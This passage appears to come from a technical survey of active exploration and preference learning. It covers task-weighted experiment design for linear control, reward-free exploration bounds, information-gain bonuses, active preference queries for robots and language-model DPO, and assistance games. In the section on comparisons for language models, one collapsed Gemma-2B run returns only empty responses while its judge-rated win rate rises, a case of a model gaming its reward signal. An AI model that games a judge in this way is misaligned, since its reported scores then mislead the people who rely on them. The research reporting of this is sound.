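Wagenmaker, Simchowitz and Jamieson (2021), in *Task-Optimal Exploration in Linear Dynamical Systems*, derive the weights from the control problem itself. Their learner runs a linear plant for $T$ steps with limited average input power, then commits to a controller, and only the cost of that controller counts. Let $\mathcal R(\hat\theta)$ be the excess cost of the controller that would be optimal for the estimate $\hat\theta$, when it runs on the true plant $\theta_\star$. This excess is zero at $\hat\theta=\theta_\star$ and never negative, so its slope there is zero too, and for small errors

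$$\mathcal R(\hat\theta)\approx\tfrac12(\hat\theta-\theta_\star)^\top\mathcal H\,(\hat\theta-\theta_\star).$$

The matrix $\mathcal H$ of second derivatives, which they call the model-task Hessian, records how much each parameter error, and each combination of errors, raises the control cost. Write $\Gamma$ for the average of $\phi_t\phi_t^\top$ over the experiment (repeated once for each state variable, since each has its own row of parameters). The estimate has a covariance of about $\sigma^2\Gamma^{-1}/T$, so the expected excess cost is proportional to

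$$\frac{\sigma^2}{T}\,\mathrm{tr}\!\left(\mathcal H\,\Gamma^{-1}\right).$$

The trace is the criterion that the experiment should minimise. With equal weights it reduces to A-optimality.

Wagenmaker and colleagues prove that, for long enough experiments on stable plants, certainty equivalence achieves this excess cost up to a logarithmic factor. They also prove that no other way of turning the same data into a controller can do better by more than such a factor, in the worst case over plants close to the true one. After a well-designed experiment, there is therefore little to gain from a more elaborate method than certainty equivalence.

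There is an obvious circularity, since both $\mathcal H$ and $\Gamma$ depend on the dynamics that the experiment is supposed to reveal. Their algorithm, TOPLE, gets round it by alternating between design and estimation:

1. Drive the plant with random noise for a short first phase.
2. Estimate $A$ and $B$ by least squares.
3. Treat the estimate as true and find the periodic input, within the power limit, that minimises the criterion.
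4. Apply that input for a phase twice as long as the last, and return to step 2.

Restricting the search to periodic inputs makes the third step a convex problem that a computer can solve quickly. Even with this restriction, TOPLE matches the best that any exploration strategy could achieve, up to constant and logarithmic factors, including those that react to every measurement.

The advantage of this approach over learning everything equally well depends on the plant. In one example, a single state variable retains a fraction $\rho$ of its value at each step, and the others retain nothing. The variable that persists is easy to excite, so a uniform design puts most of its energy into the others. But disturbances also accumulate in that variable, so most of the control cost arises there, and TOPLE concentrates on it. As $\rho$ approaches 1, the advantage over uniform identification grows without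 limit. In another example, the plant has the same dynamics in all $d$ directions, but deviations in one of them are penalized more heavily. TOPLE's excess cost is then lower than that of uniform identification by a factor of order $d$, and lower than that of the best Gaussian noise by a factor of order $d^2$. TOPLE kept these advantages in simulations of 60,000 steps, even though the competing designs were computed from the true dynamics, which TOPLE had to learn.

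The same paper shows why an experiment differs from a long run of adaptive control. Any learner whose regret over $T$ steps is at most $R$ must end with a controller whose excess cost is at least of order $1/R$. A learner with the optimal regret rate of $\sqrt T$ therefore has an excess cost at least of order $1/\sqrt T$, while a dedicated experiment reaches $1/T$. After 10,000 steps, ignoring constants, these are 1/100 and 1/10,000. The gap arises because a low-regret learner soon settles close to $u=Kx$ and then explores too little in the directions that would improve $K$.

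*Active Learning for Control-Oriented Identification of Nonlinear Systems* (2024) extends the weighted criterion to smooth nonlinear dynamics. Some parameter errors may not affect the cost, in which case $\mathcal H$ is zero in those directions. The method adds a small regularising term so that it still explores them to some extent.

### Guarantees when the noise is not random

These designs depend on an estimate of how informative an input will be, and early estimates can be badly wrong. In *Robust Dual Control based on Gain Scheduling* (2020), Venkatasubramanian, Köhler and colleagues started from randomly excited data and explored with feedback plus Gaussian noise. They had to assume that the data would be about as varied as predicted. Their later method, in *Sequential learning and control* (2023), replaces the noise with a sum of sinusoids whose effect they can bound in advance for every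 plant consistent with the prior data. It looks for the weakest such input that guarantees, with a chosen probability, a required level of control performance after the experiment.

They tested the sinusoids on a chain of four state variables in which the input enters at one end and hardly reaches the other. Random inputs with the same energy excited the far end only about a tenth as much as the sinusoids did. On the performance measure for this plant (lower is better), a robust controller scored 3.05 without further exploration, and a controller with exact knowledge scored 2.65. But however much energy the method used for exploration, it could guarantee a score no better than about 2.85, partly because the controller design is conservative.

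Gaussian noise is also a generous assumption. If a plant is slightly nonlinear, a linear model's error is neither random nor independent from step to step, and it need not average out. *Robust targeted exploration for systems with non-stochastic disturbances* (Venkatasubramanian, Köhler and colleagues, 2024) assumes only a bound on the total energy of the disturbance. For example, suppose a system has a single unknown gain, $y=\theta u+w$, and over $T$ steps the squared disturbances add up to at most $\gamma T$ and the squared inputs add up to $\bar u^2T$. The squared distance between the least-squares estimate and any gain that fits the data is then at most $\gamma/\bar u^2$, which does not depend on $T$. With independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the squared error would be of order $\sigma^2/(\bar u^2T)$ and would shrink as the experiment got longer. With only the energy bound, a longer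 experiment may not narrow the range of possible gains at all, and the reliable remedy is a stronger input. The paper's design method therefore computes input amplitudes large enough to guarantee the required accuracy.

### Exploring before the task is known

A robot may be able to experiment before anyone assigns it a task. *Diagnose, Recover, Certify* (2026) considers a system that has detected a change in its dynamics and has only a few test runs before its next task arrives. The method chooses runs that would be useful across a distribution of possible tasks. *Information-theoretic receding-horizon active learning of nonlinear dynamical systems* (2026) requires only a region of states and inputs in which predictions must be accurate, instead of a task distribution. Its method plans inputs to reduce the average uncertainty of predictions over that region, even when the plant is operating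 outside it.

In reward-free exploration, the agent explores an MDP for a number of episodes without seeing any reward. It is then given any reward function and must find a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best one without exploring further. In reward-agnostic exploration, the reward function comes from a list of moderate length that was fixed beforehand. In both settings, the data can be used for many objectives, including one that people specify later by comparing behaviours.

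Ridel and Cohen (2026), in *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration*, settled how many episodes this takes when the dynamics may differ at each step of an episode. Let there be $S$ states, $A$ actions and $H$ steps per episode, with rewards between 0 and 1 per step. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the requirement for small $\varepsilon$ is

$$\frac{H^3SA}{\varepsilon^2}\ \text{(reward-agnostic)},\qquad \frac{H^3S^2A}{\varepsilon^2}\ \text{(reward-free)}.$$

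Finding a good policy for one known reward already takes the first of these numbers, so preparing for a list of rewards requires little extra exploration. Preparing for every conceivable reward takes $S$ times as much. With 50 states, 4 actions, 10 steps and $\varepsilon=1$, the formulas give 200,000 for a list of rewards and 10 million for every conceivable reward.

The extra factor arises because the reward is not known in advance. For a known reward, the agent needs only one average for each action, the expected value of the next state, and after $N$ trials its error is of order $1/\sqrt N$. For an arbitrary later reward, small errors in all $S$ transition probabilities can add up instead of cancelling, which gives an error of order $\sqrt{S/N}$. In 2021, Ménard and colleagues presented an algorithm that met the reward-free requirement. Ridel and Cohen proved that no algorithm can do better,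 as Li and colleagues had conjectured.

Their other result allows a larger $\varepsilon$. Li and colleagues' reward-agnostic method reaches the optimal number only when a further term, $H^6S^4A^4/\varepsilon$, is negligible. For a problem with 10 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, that requires $\varepsilon$ to be below about one in 64 million. Ridel and Cohen reduced the term to $H^4S^2A/\varepsilon$, which is negligible in the same problem when $\varepsilon$ is below about one in 100, again ignoring constants and logarithms.

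The new method builds an exploration policy and uses it to collect data and estimate the dynamics. Once the reward is known, it plans with a penalty for relying on poorly explored actions. The exploration policy approximately maximises $\sum\log\mu_h(s,a)$, where $\mu_h(s,a)$ is the probability of being in state $s$ and taking action $a$ at step $h$. This is D-optimality again, because in a table of separate transition probabilities the information about each entry is proportional to the number of visits, and the log-determinant becomes a sum of logarithms. The logarithm heavily penalises leaving any reachable state-action pair unvisited. If $\mu^\star$ denotes the probabilities under the best exploration policy and $\mu^\pi$ those under any other policy, then $\sum\mu^\pi_h(s,a)/\mu^\star_h(s,a)\le SAH$, where $S$, $A$ and $H$ are the numbers of states, actions and steps. The data will therefore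 cover reasonably well whatever the later reward favours.

### Information gain as a bonus, and the noise trap

In large problems nobody can compute such a policy exactly. A common shortcut pays the agent for learning. VIME, which Houthooft and colleagues introduced in 2016, changes the reward to

$$r'(s,a,s')=r(s,a)+\eta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(b_{\text{new}}\,\|\,b_{\text{old}}\big),$$

where the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the observed transition has moved the belief about the dynamics. On average over the possible next states it equals the information gain. The designer has to choose the weight $\eta$, as in explicit dual control.

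A cruder bonus rewards the agent for prediction error. In a well-known failure case, the environment contains a television that shows random pictures. The agent's predictions about the screen are always wrong, so it collects the bonus forever by watching. This happens because the bonus doesn't distinguish noise, which no amount of data removes, from error that more data would reduce.

Information gain avoids the trap. Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, show how to estimate it from an ensemble, a set of $m$ models that all fit the data so far:

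$$\text{gain}(s,a)\approx H\Big[\tfrac1m\sum_i p_i(s'\mid s,a)\Big]-\tfrac1m\sum_i H\big[p_i(s'\mid s,a)\big].$$

The first term is the total uncertainty about the next state, and the second is the part due to noise under each model. Suppose the delivery robot has two models and passes a fountain that starts or stops at random. Both models give even odds, so each term is 1 bit and the gain is zero. The robot then reaches a gate it has never pushed, which one model predicts will open and the other predicts is locked. The total uncertainty is still 1 bit, but neither model's prediction includes any noise, so the gain from pushing the gate is 1 bit. A bonus for total uncertainty would be the same for the fountain and the gate.

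Caron and colleagues found the same pattern when they fitted an ensemble to data that were much noisier in the middle of the range. Total uncertainty peaked in the middle, where data were plentiful, while the estimated information gain stayed low there and rose where data were missing. When the noise is uniform, the two measures are high in similar places. Caron and colleagues also prove that, under mild conditions, the information-gain bonus goes to zero as the belief settles on the true dynamics, so in the long run it no longer distorts the task.

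*Information Maximizing Exploration with a Latent Dynamics Model* (Barron, Ben Amor and Obst, 2018) tested two exploration bonuses, VIME and a variant that needs less computation, by adding each to a standard learning algorithm. On a two-link pendulum that earned a reward only at the goal, the algorithm failed to learn consistently without a bonus and succeeded with either one. On a simulated four-legged walker with a detailed reward, both bonuses made it slightly worse. Each result averages only three runs, so this is weak evidence that the bonuses hurt, but one would expect a small loss when the reward already guides the agent well. The bonuses also reward discoveries that are irrelevant to the task, such as the colour of the front door.

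### When the bonus fades too fast

Kandemir and Çelikok (2026) showed in October, in *What Information Buys in Active Inference*, that the bonus fades too fast, though its fading is usually considered an advantage. Active inference is a theory from neuroscience in which an agent scores each action by its expected reward plus the information it is expected to yield. They compared active inference with Bayes-UCBVI, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that instead adds an allowance for error to each action's estimated value. The greedy versions of the two agents differ only in which term they add.

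Such an agent may give up on the best action unless the added term is at least as large as the amount by which it might be underestimating that action. After $N$ trials the likely error is of order $1/\sqrt N$, but the information gain from one more trial is of order $1/N$. These are roughly 0.1 and 0.01 after 100 trials, and 0.01 and 0.0001 after 10,000. Multiplying the gain by a constant delays the point at which it becomes too small, but doesn't prevent it.

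As a result, the agent can permanently abandon the best action. Suppose that action gives a run of poor results by chance, and its estimated value falls below that of a safe alternative. If the bonus is too small to make up the difference, the agent switches to the alternative. It then collects no more data about the best action, so neither the estimate nor the bonus changes, and it never switches back. Kandemir and Çelikok construct an MDP with four states and two actions where this happens with probability at least 1/24, however large a fixed weight the designer gives the bonus. Expected regret therefore grows in proportion to the number of episodes. The usual form of active inference, which chooses actions at random but favours better ones, avoids this problem. Its regret still grows at the same rate because it never stops taking inferior actions.

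Taking the square root of the information gain fixes the mismatch. By Pinsker's inequality, if the divergence between two distributions is $D$, the averages of a function under them differ by at most the function's range times $\sqrt{D/2}$. The calibrated bonus is therefore the square root of the gain, multiplied by the range of possible future values and a logarithmic factor, plus a smaller correction. Regret then grows only as $\sqrt T$. Raising the gain to a power above one half leads to lock-outs, while a lower power makes the agent explore too much.

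Even so, calibration only makes the bonus as good as those in older methods. For a fixed reward, the regret bound for calibrated active inference is larger than the one for Bayes-UCBVI by a factor of the square root of the number of states that can follow an action. This is because the active inference bonus covers errors in the whole distribution over next states, when only the error in one average over that distribution matters.

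This wider coverage is useful when the goals depend on the data. Suppose an adversary sees everything the agent has observed before choosing the reward function for the next episode. An allowance that is accurate for any goal fixed in advance can fail for a goal chosen to exploit the errors in this data set, just as a statistical test can fail when the hypothesis is chosen after seeing the results. Bayes-UCBVI can then keep acting suboptimally, with regret of at least order $K/\ln K$ over $K$ episodes. Calibrated information gain does not depend on the reward, so it protects against all goals simultaneously, and regret grows only as $\sqrt K$. Older methods that bound the error in the whole distribution offer similar protection, so the advantage is only over allowances tailored to one value function.

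Protecting against goals chosen by an adversary increases regret by a factor of $\sqrt S$ on the hardest problems, which corresponds to the factor of $S$ more episodes that reward-free exploration needs. An agent that also treats past goals as evidence about the dynamics can reduce the increase in regret to a factor of $S^{1/4}$, because an adversary who knows the dynamics reveals some of that knowledge through its choice of goals. Goals that change from episode to episode but were fixed in advance do not increase regret.

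The same problem arises without an adversary when an agent sets its own goals from what it has observed. Kandemir and Çelikok show that Bayes-UCBVI can lock itself out under such a rule too. In all these cases, the agent knows its current goal before it acts and is uncertain only about the dynamics.

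## Active preference queries: choosing which comparison to ask for

The delivery robot can't learn by driving whether its owner minds wheel marks on the lawn. People can't reliably score a robot's behaviour, and demonstrating the right behaviour is hard when the robot has many joints. It is easier for them to answer a preference query, in which the robot shows two ways of doing the task and the person picks the better one. Each answer gives at most one bit of information, so the choice of pairs matters.

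### From an answer to a belief

Most researchers in this field describe a trajectory $\xi$, the whole course of a behaviour, by a short list of features $\Phi(\xi)$, and assume its reward is a weighted sum, $R(\xi)=w\cdot\Phi(\xi)$. The designer supplies the features, and the person's weights $w$ are unknown. For the delivery robot, the features could be the minutes a delivery takes and the metres of lawn the robot crosses. Suppose the owner's reward falls by 1 point for each minute and by 0, 1 or 2 points for each metre of lawn, and the robot assigns equal probability to these three values.

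The robot offers a choice between trajectory A, which crosses three metres of lawn, and trajectory B, which keeps to the path and takes three minutes longer. If a metre of lawn costs $w$ points, A is better by $3-3w$. To learn from the answer, the robot needs a response model. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, named after a 1952 paper by Bradley and Terry:

$$P(\text{A}\mid w)=\frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)}+e^{R(B)}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(R(A)-R(B))}}.$$

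When the two rewards are equal, the person picks at random, and as the gap widens, they become almost certain to pick the better option. Many versions multiply the rewards by a coefficient $\beta$, which is larger for more reliable people.

Here, if the penalty per metre of lawn is 0, 1 or 2 points, the model gives a probability of 0.95, 0.50 or 0.05, respectively, that the owner picks A. If the owner picks B, Bayes' rule changes the probabilities of these penalties from one third each to 0.03, 0.33 and 0.64. The expected penalty rises from 1 to 1.6 points per metre.

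The robot now mainly needs to learn whether sparing a metre of lawn is worth one minute or two. Repeating the question would yield 0.26 bits. Asking for a choice between saving nine minutes and sparing six metres of lawn would yield 0.69 bits, because the two values predict opposite answers.

With several continuous weights, the robot can't tabulate its belief, so it samples weight vectors from that belief and scores each candidate question by averaging over the sample.

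### Volume removal and the two identical options

If people never made mistakes, each answer would rule out every weight vector on one side of a plane. The best question would then cut the remaining volume in half, as in a game of twenty questions. Volume removal extends this idea to noisy answers. It multiplies the belief by the probability of the answer and measures how much total probability disappears before rescaling to a total of 1. Let $p$ be the probability that the person picks A, averaged over the belief. The expected loss is then

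$$1-p^2-(1-p)^2=2p(1-p),$$

which is largest when $p=\tfrac12$. Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, used a slightly different form, the smaller of the two possible losses, which has its maximum at the same place.

In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) noticed that a useless question reaches this maximum. If the robot shows the same trajectory twice, the person picks either copy with probability one half, whatever their weights. Either answer therefore halves the probability of every set of weights, and rescaling restores the robot's original belief. The method had worked in practice only because the numerical search usually got stuck at a more informative pair. Even then, it tended to choose pairs that people could hardly tell apart. For example, a robot that considers all preferred speeds from 0 to 10 metres per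 second equally likely would ask whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1.

Adding an "about equal" button helps somewhat. The response model that Bıyık and colleagues tested predicts that a person shown two identical trajectories presses the button 46% of the time and picks each copy 27% of the time. Volume removal gives its highest score to queries whose three responses are equally likely, so the identical pair no longer scores highest. Even with the button, however, volume removal learned more slowly than information gain in their simulations.

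A similar mistake can stop learning when the robot asks for demonstrations instead of comparisons. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) studies a learner that picks a starting state and asks an expert to demonstrate from there. An earlier rule was to pick the states where the expert's actions were hardest to predict. The paper's test world contains a jail with no exit, where every action is equally good, so the expert acts at random. A learner using the earlier rule asked for demonstrations from the jail every time and learned nothing useful.

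### The robot's uncertainty minus the person's

Information gain avoids both failures. For an answer $q$ to a question $Q$, it equals

$$I(w;q\mid Q)=H(q\mid Q)-\mathbb{E}_w\big[H(q\mid w,Q)\big].$$

The first term is the robot's uncertainty about what the person will answer. The second is the person's own uncertainty, which would remain even if the robot knew the weights. The gain is the first term minus the second. For two identical trajectories, both terms are 1 bit, so the gain is zero. An ensemble of dynamics models uses the same subtraction to ignore a randomly switching fountain. If half the plausible weights make A almost certain and the other half make B almost certain, the first term is still 1 bit, but the second is close to zero, so the gain is nearly 1 bit. Volume removal gives this question the same score as the one about identical trajectories. For the robot's first question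 about the lawn, the terms are 1 and 0.52 bits, so the gain is 0.48 bits.

Bıyık and colleagues describe the resulting questions as easy, since a large second term counts against a question. That is a good description early on. Once the belief is narrow, with covariance $\Sigma$, the gain is approximately

$$\tfrac12\,p(1-p)\,\psi^\top\Sigma\,\psi\quad\text{(in nats)},$$

where $\psi=\Phi(A)-\Phi(B)$ is the difference in features. This is large when the trajectories differ greatly and yet $p$ is near one half. A robot that is almost sure the owner would trade a metre of lawn for a minute should therefore offer ten metres against ten minutes, which the owner will find hard to decide. The identical pair also has $p=\tfrac12$, but its $\psi$ is zero. The simulations fit this account: information gain reduced wrong answers most clearly in the early questions.

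Finding the best sequence of questions is computationally intractable in general, so these methods choose one question at a time. The 2019 paper included a proof that this greedy procedure comes close to the best sequence. The journal version, *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020), withdraws the guarantee. The proof required that a question's benefit never grow as answers come in, and information gain lacks this property when later questions depend on earlier answers.

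The same gap affects their stopping rule. They stop when no question's information gain exceeds its cost, and both papers present this as optimal. But the proof only compares stopping with asking a fixed list of further questions, not with choosing later questions based on earlier answers. Suppose the robot is 95% sure that its owner has ordinary tastes and divides the rest equally between two unusual ones. Any single question with two possible answers yields at most 0.286 bits, so if each question costs 0.29, the rule stops at once. But the robot could ask whether the owner's tastes are unusual and, only if they are, ask which kind. That plan yields 0.336 bits for an expected cost of 0.305. The rule is a sensible approximation, but it can stop too early.

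### What happened when people answered

Bıyık and colleagues tested the two rules on 15 people in two simulations, driving and a robot tossing an object into baskets, and on 12 people with a real Fetch robot, which has wheels and one arm. Each person answered 30 questions per task, 15 from each rule, in random order and without knowing which rule had chosen each question. After every question they rated how easy it was to choose, and they rated the information-gain questions easier in all three tasks (p < 0.005). With these questions they also reported fewer pairs they could not tell apart, though the difference was significant only in driving and tossing, not on the Fetch.

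For the two simulations, participants then compared the behaviours learned from the two sets of answers and preferred the one learned through information gain (p < 0.05). Participants did not answer randomly chosen questions, so the study shows that information gain beats volume removal, a rule with a known defect, but not that active selection beats choosing questions at random. In simulation, where that comparison was made, information gain produced only slightly fewer wrong answers than random questions did.

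The 2020 paper reports a second Fetch study, in which 15 people trained the robot in two ways. One used five demonstrations, which participants gave by steering the arm from a keyboard. The other used one demonstration and 15 comparisons. Participants judged that the robot trained the second way did the task better, and they preferred that way of training (both p < 0.05). Many had struggled with the keyboard, and the robot trained only on demonstrations sometimes learned to avoid the obstacle so strongly that it didn't reach for the goal.

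Yet participants did not find the comparisons easier (p = 0.297). Several complained about the wait, because the robot took about 45 seconds to compute each question. The robot chose its questions by volume removal, and one participant found it tricky to infer what they were about. Combining demonstrations and comparisons performed well here, but the study can't separate the effect of actively choosing comparisons from the effect of asking for them at all.

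Choosing questions in batches shortens the wait for each question. Bıyık, Anari and Sadigh (2024), in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, choose ten at a time from a prepared set of 500,000 pairs. The ten questions that are most informative individually tend to be near-copies of each other, and the robot gets no answers within a batch that would let it skip the copies. Their best method therefore scores a batch on both how informative each question is and how much the questions differ. Across four simulated tasks, batching cut the time per question from 36–146 seconds to about 3 seconds. Simulated people who never made mistakes supplied the answers, and the batches beat random questions, many of which were redundant.

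They also asked each of ten people 150 questions per task, choosing the questions in batches by volume removal. About 70 answers were enough for safe and sensible driving, although the study had no comparison group. The learned weights reflected some individual tastes. One participant preferred hitting the other car to leaving the road, and another treated some collisions as near misses, acceptable for the sake of speed.

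### Asking about what will change the decision

Information gain can favour asking the owner a useless question, just as it favoured looking at the front door. Suppose the owner wants one of two routes and prefers either red or blue parcel bags, with both options equally likely in each case. The robot has only grey bags. The owner always answers a question about colour correctly, but picks the wrong route a quarter of the time because the two look alike on a screen.

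The colour question has no noise, so it yields 1 bit. The route question yields $1-H(0.25)=0.19$ bits. A robot that maximises information gain will therefore ask about colour. But an answer about the route would raise its chance of taking the right route from 0.5 to 0.75. If the right route earns 10 and the wrong one nothing, the value of information is 2.5 for the route question and 0 for the colour question.

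The task-weighted designs for identifying dynamics correct the same fault. Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, correct it for preference queries. The designer chooses a function $f(R_w,R_{w'})$ that measures how far two reward functions agree in the respects that matter, such as how they rank trajectories. Ideally the robot would choose the question that brings its reward function into closest agreement with the true one. It doesn't know the true one, so it draws a second sample from its own belief to stand in for it:

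$$\max_Q\ \mathbb{E}_{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{w,w'\mid q}\big[f(R_w,R_{w'})\big].$$

Evaluating this directly would require sampling from a separate updated belief for every possible answer to every candidate question. Bayes' rule lets us rewrite it as an average over the current belief, so one set of samples can score every candidate question. Information gain is the special case in which $f$ is the logarithm of the updated belief.

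For the delivery robot, let $f$ be 1 if two reward functions favour the same route and 0 otherwise.

| Question | Information gain (bits) | Chance of the right route | Expected agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Colour of the bags | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Route | 0.19 | 0.75 | 0.625 |

The agreement measure has an advantage over the value of information when the robot looks only one answer ahead. After one answer about the route, a second answer with an independent error would either raise the robot's belief in its chosen route to 0.9 or lower it to 0.5. The robot would have no reason to switch routes in either case, so a second question on its own has no value of information, even though two more questions would raise the chance of choosing the right route to 0.84. The expected agreement rises to 0.70 with the second question, so a robot using that measure would keep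 asking.

Ellis and colleagues tested their rules for choosing queries on rewards that a system learns in one setting and uses in another. In one test, a robot learned where to hold a spoon for a patient by showing trajectories of one type of arm, then had to apply the result to a different type. In another, a system learned to judge writing quality from comparisons of Reddit comments on veterinary questions, then applied this to comments on philosophy. In a third, synthetic test, ten of the fifteen features took different values in the second setting. The rules outperformed information gain in all three tests, by up to 85%. However, all the answers were simulated, and the scores measured the same kinds of agreement that the rules were built to increase, so the tests favoured the rules.

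Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020) proposed an alternative that looks for two plausible weight vectors where mistaking one for the other would lead to a poor trajectory. The robot shows the person the best trajectory for each and asks which is better. To do this, it must be able to compute the best trajectory for any weights, which is often too slow.

### A guarantee on the resulting policy

Bajgar and colleagues target regret directly. They seek a probably approximately correct (PAC) policy, which here means one whose regret is below $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. One of their examples shows why uncertainty about the reward is a poor basis for choosing queries. In one state, the first action earns either 5 or 7 and the second earns 1. In another state, each of two actions earns 3 with probability 0.9 and 2 otherwise. An older rule, based on uncertainty in the expert's action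 probabilities, selects the first state. But the learner already knows the best action there, so a demonstration could change its choice only in the second state.

For each state, their method, PAC-EIG, compares the action the learner would currently take with each alternative, and classifies the loss from not taking the alternative as zero, small or large. It then asks for the demonstration that yields the most information about these classes. In the first state above, the loss is zero whichever reward is true, so a demonstration would add no information about its class.

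This bounds the expected number of demonstrations, even when the expert makes mistakes. As long as no policy meets the PAC standard, there must be a state where any action the learner chooses has an appreciable chance of being clearly worse than the best one. The expert would behave differently there depending on whether the learner's action is good or bad, so a demonstration from that state yields some minimum amount of information. Dividing the initial uncertainty, which is finite, by that minimum gives the bound.

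The bound is very loose. With 100 states, four actions, a discount factor of 0.9, an expert with $\beta=4$, and $\varepsilon=\delta=0.1$, it allows about 1.5 trillion demonstrations. In a test on a grid of 100 squares with two possible starting squares, a variant of the method met that PAC standard within 50 single-action demonstrations. The variant weights each state by how often the policy visits it. Without the weighting, PAC-EIG did no better than information gain about the reward, so most of the benefit came from ignoring squares that the policy would hardly visit. On a smaller grid where every square was an equally likely start, learning about the reward and learning about regret worked about equally well.

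### Comparisons for language models

Developers of language models collect comparisons on a far larger scale. A person or another model picks the better of two responses to a prompt. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model on these choices. It uses the Bradley–Terry formula, but derives a response's reward from how much more probable the response is under the model being trained than under a fixed reference model.

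*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, April 2026) tested whether actively choosing comparisons works better than choosing them at random. At each step, the model being trained generated several responses per prompt, and a judge labelled some of the pairs. One version chose pairs at random, while the active version chose the prompts with the most varied responses and then the pairs with the largest gap in implied reward. Both were allowed the same number of labels. The judges were a weak reward model (DeBERTa), two stronger ones (Skywork and Beaver), and models from the GPT-5 family. The table shows some of the results for training on harmlessness. The win rate is the share of comparisons with the starting model that the trained model wins, and the last two columns give the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on standard tests of general ability. All figures are averages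 of three runs.

| Judge and trained model | Win rate, random | Win rate, active | Ability, random | Ability, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-1.7B | 0.85 | 0.66 | +0.5 | +0.7 |
| Skywork, Qwen3-1.7B | 0.61 | 0.62 | +1.2 | +0.3 |
| DeBERTa, Qwen3-1.7B | 0.98 | 0.97 | −5.3 | −2.1 |
| Beaver, Gemma-2B | 0.55 | 0.76 | −9.6 | +0.1 |

Active selection gave no consistent improvement in win rate, and each cycle of choosing pairs and training on them took 181 seconds instead of 9. But it made training more stable for Gemma-2B, the most fragile of the models. With random pairs, some Gemma-2B runs collapsed. One ended up returning only empty responses, while its win rate according to the Beaver judge rose above 0.7. The last row reflects such collapses, and its win rates vary too much between runs to show a real difference.

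The result provides little evidence about information gain, because Oh and colleagues tested a different rule. When the gap in implied reward is large, the model already predicts which response will win. The robot's-uncertainty term would then be small, and selecting by information gain would usually exclude the pair. They also tested only models with at most 7 billion parameters, and no people supplied labels during training.

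Two other papers report gains. In *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2025) choose prompts instead of pairs. They generate several responses to each prompt, use an existing reward model to predict the preference for every pair, and compute the variance of those predictions. The variance is low for "Are you an AI assistant?", which gets nearly interchangeable responses, and high for "How to hack a computer?", which gets both refusals and harmful instructions.

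They prove that the size of the DPO training update from a prompt is at most proportional to the cube root of this variance. If the predicted preferences are all 55 to 45, the variance is 0.0025. If they are all 90 to 10, it is 0.16, which is 64 times as high and makes the limit on the update four times as high. Low-variance prompts can therefore produce only small updates, though a high limit doesn't guarantee a useful one. In their experiments, high-variance prompts gave better results than random ones. With human labels from UltraFeedback, a public collection of comparisons, training on the top 10% of prompts by variance gave better results than training on all of them. Selection still worked when the reward model that scored the prompts had only 1 billion parameters.

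Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, start from a fixed set of response pairs and try to predict the winner of every one. Standard experimental designs, such as the D-optimal designs also used for dynamics, reduce uncertainty about reward differences wherever that uncertainty is large, even if the winner is already clear. Suppose the learner is confident that the difference lies between 0.5 and 2.5 for one pair, and between −0.2 and 0.4 for another. The first interval is wider, but it excludes zero, so only the second pair needs more data. Their design therefore divides the uncertainty about each pair by the size of its reward difference and minimises the largest ratio. Like the rule for regret, this directs questions to uncertainty that could still change the learner's answer. The true differences are unknown, so the algorithm uses its current estimates.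 On real and synthetic data, it needed fewer labels than existing methods.

### Where choosing the question pays

In the settings where active selection does well, many of the candidate questions are nearly worthless, and the learner can recognise them before anyone answers. Bıyık's robot experiments used a reward that was linear in a handful of features and a pool of pairs generated by random actions, and many of the pairs were redundant. Guo and colleagues had prompts with interchangeable responses and a reward model that could identify those prompts. Zhao and Jun had fixed pairs with features for each one, and assumed that their model could represent the true preferences. If the response model is wrong, the learner may misjudge which questions are worthless.

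Oh and colleagues suggest that random choice does well in their setting because the model continually generates fresh responses and can learn something from almost any pair of them. When most pairs are about equally useful, a selection rule can improve little on random choice, and a rule that favours one kind of pair can reduce the variety of the training data.

How long to spend choosing a question also depends on the time and effort needed to answer it. Three minutes of computing may be worthwhile if it saves a specialist an hour of labelling, but not if another model supplies labels in seconds. A robot's owner also has to wait for the next question. The participants who waited 45 seconds for each question to be computed might have been better off with a slightly less informative one that appeared immediately.

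## Assistance games: learning the objective while acting for a person

An assistance game is a mathematical model of a robot that works for a person while learning what the person wants. A robot that asks preference queries delays its work until it has learned enough, but in an assistance game it can start working, watch what the person does, and ask only when an answer would change its next step. Fern and colleagues described an early version in 2014, an MDP in which the person's goal is a hidden part of the state. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gave the general definition.

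The person and the robot act in the same environment, and each observes the other's actions. The dynamics $T(s'\mid s,a^H,a^R)$ and the shared reward $R(s,a^H,a^R;\theta)$ depend on both the person's action $a^H$ and the robot's action $a^R$. The person knows the reward parameters $\theta$, while the robot starts with only a prior belief about them. The robot always tries to maximise the person's reward. If it watches its owner make coffee every morning, it should learn to bring the owner coffee rather than to want coffee for itself.

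### Turning the person into part of the environment

Suppose the robot has a response model $\pi^H(a^H\mid s,\theta)$, which gives the probability of each of the person's actions. From the robot's point of view, the next state then follows

$$P(s'\mid s,\theta,a^R)=\sum_{a^H}\pi^H(a^H\mid s,\theta)\,T(s'\mid s,a^H,a^R),$$

and each action it sees the person take is an observation that updates its belief:

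$$b'(\theta)\propto \pi^H(a^H\mid s,\theta)\,b(\theta).$$

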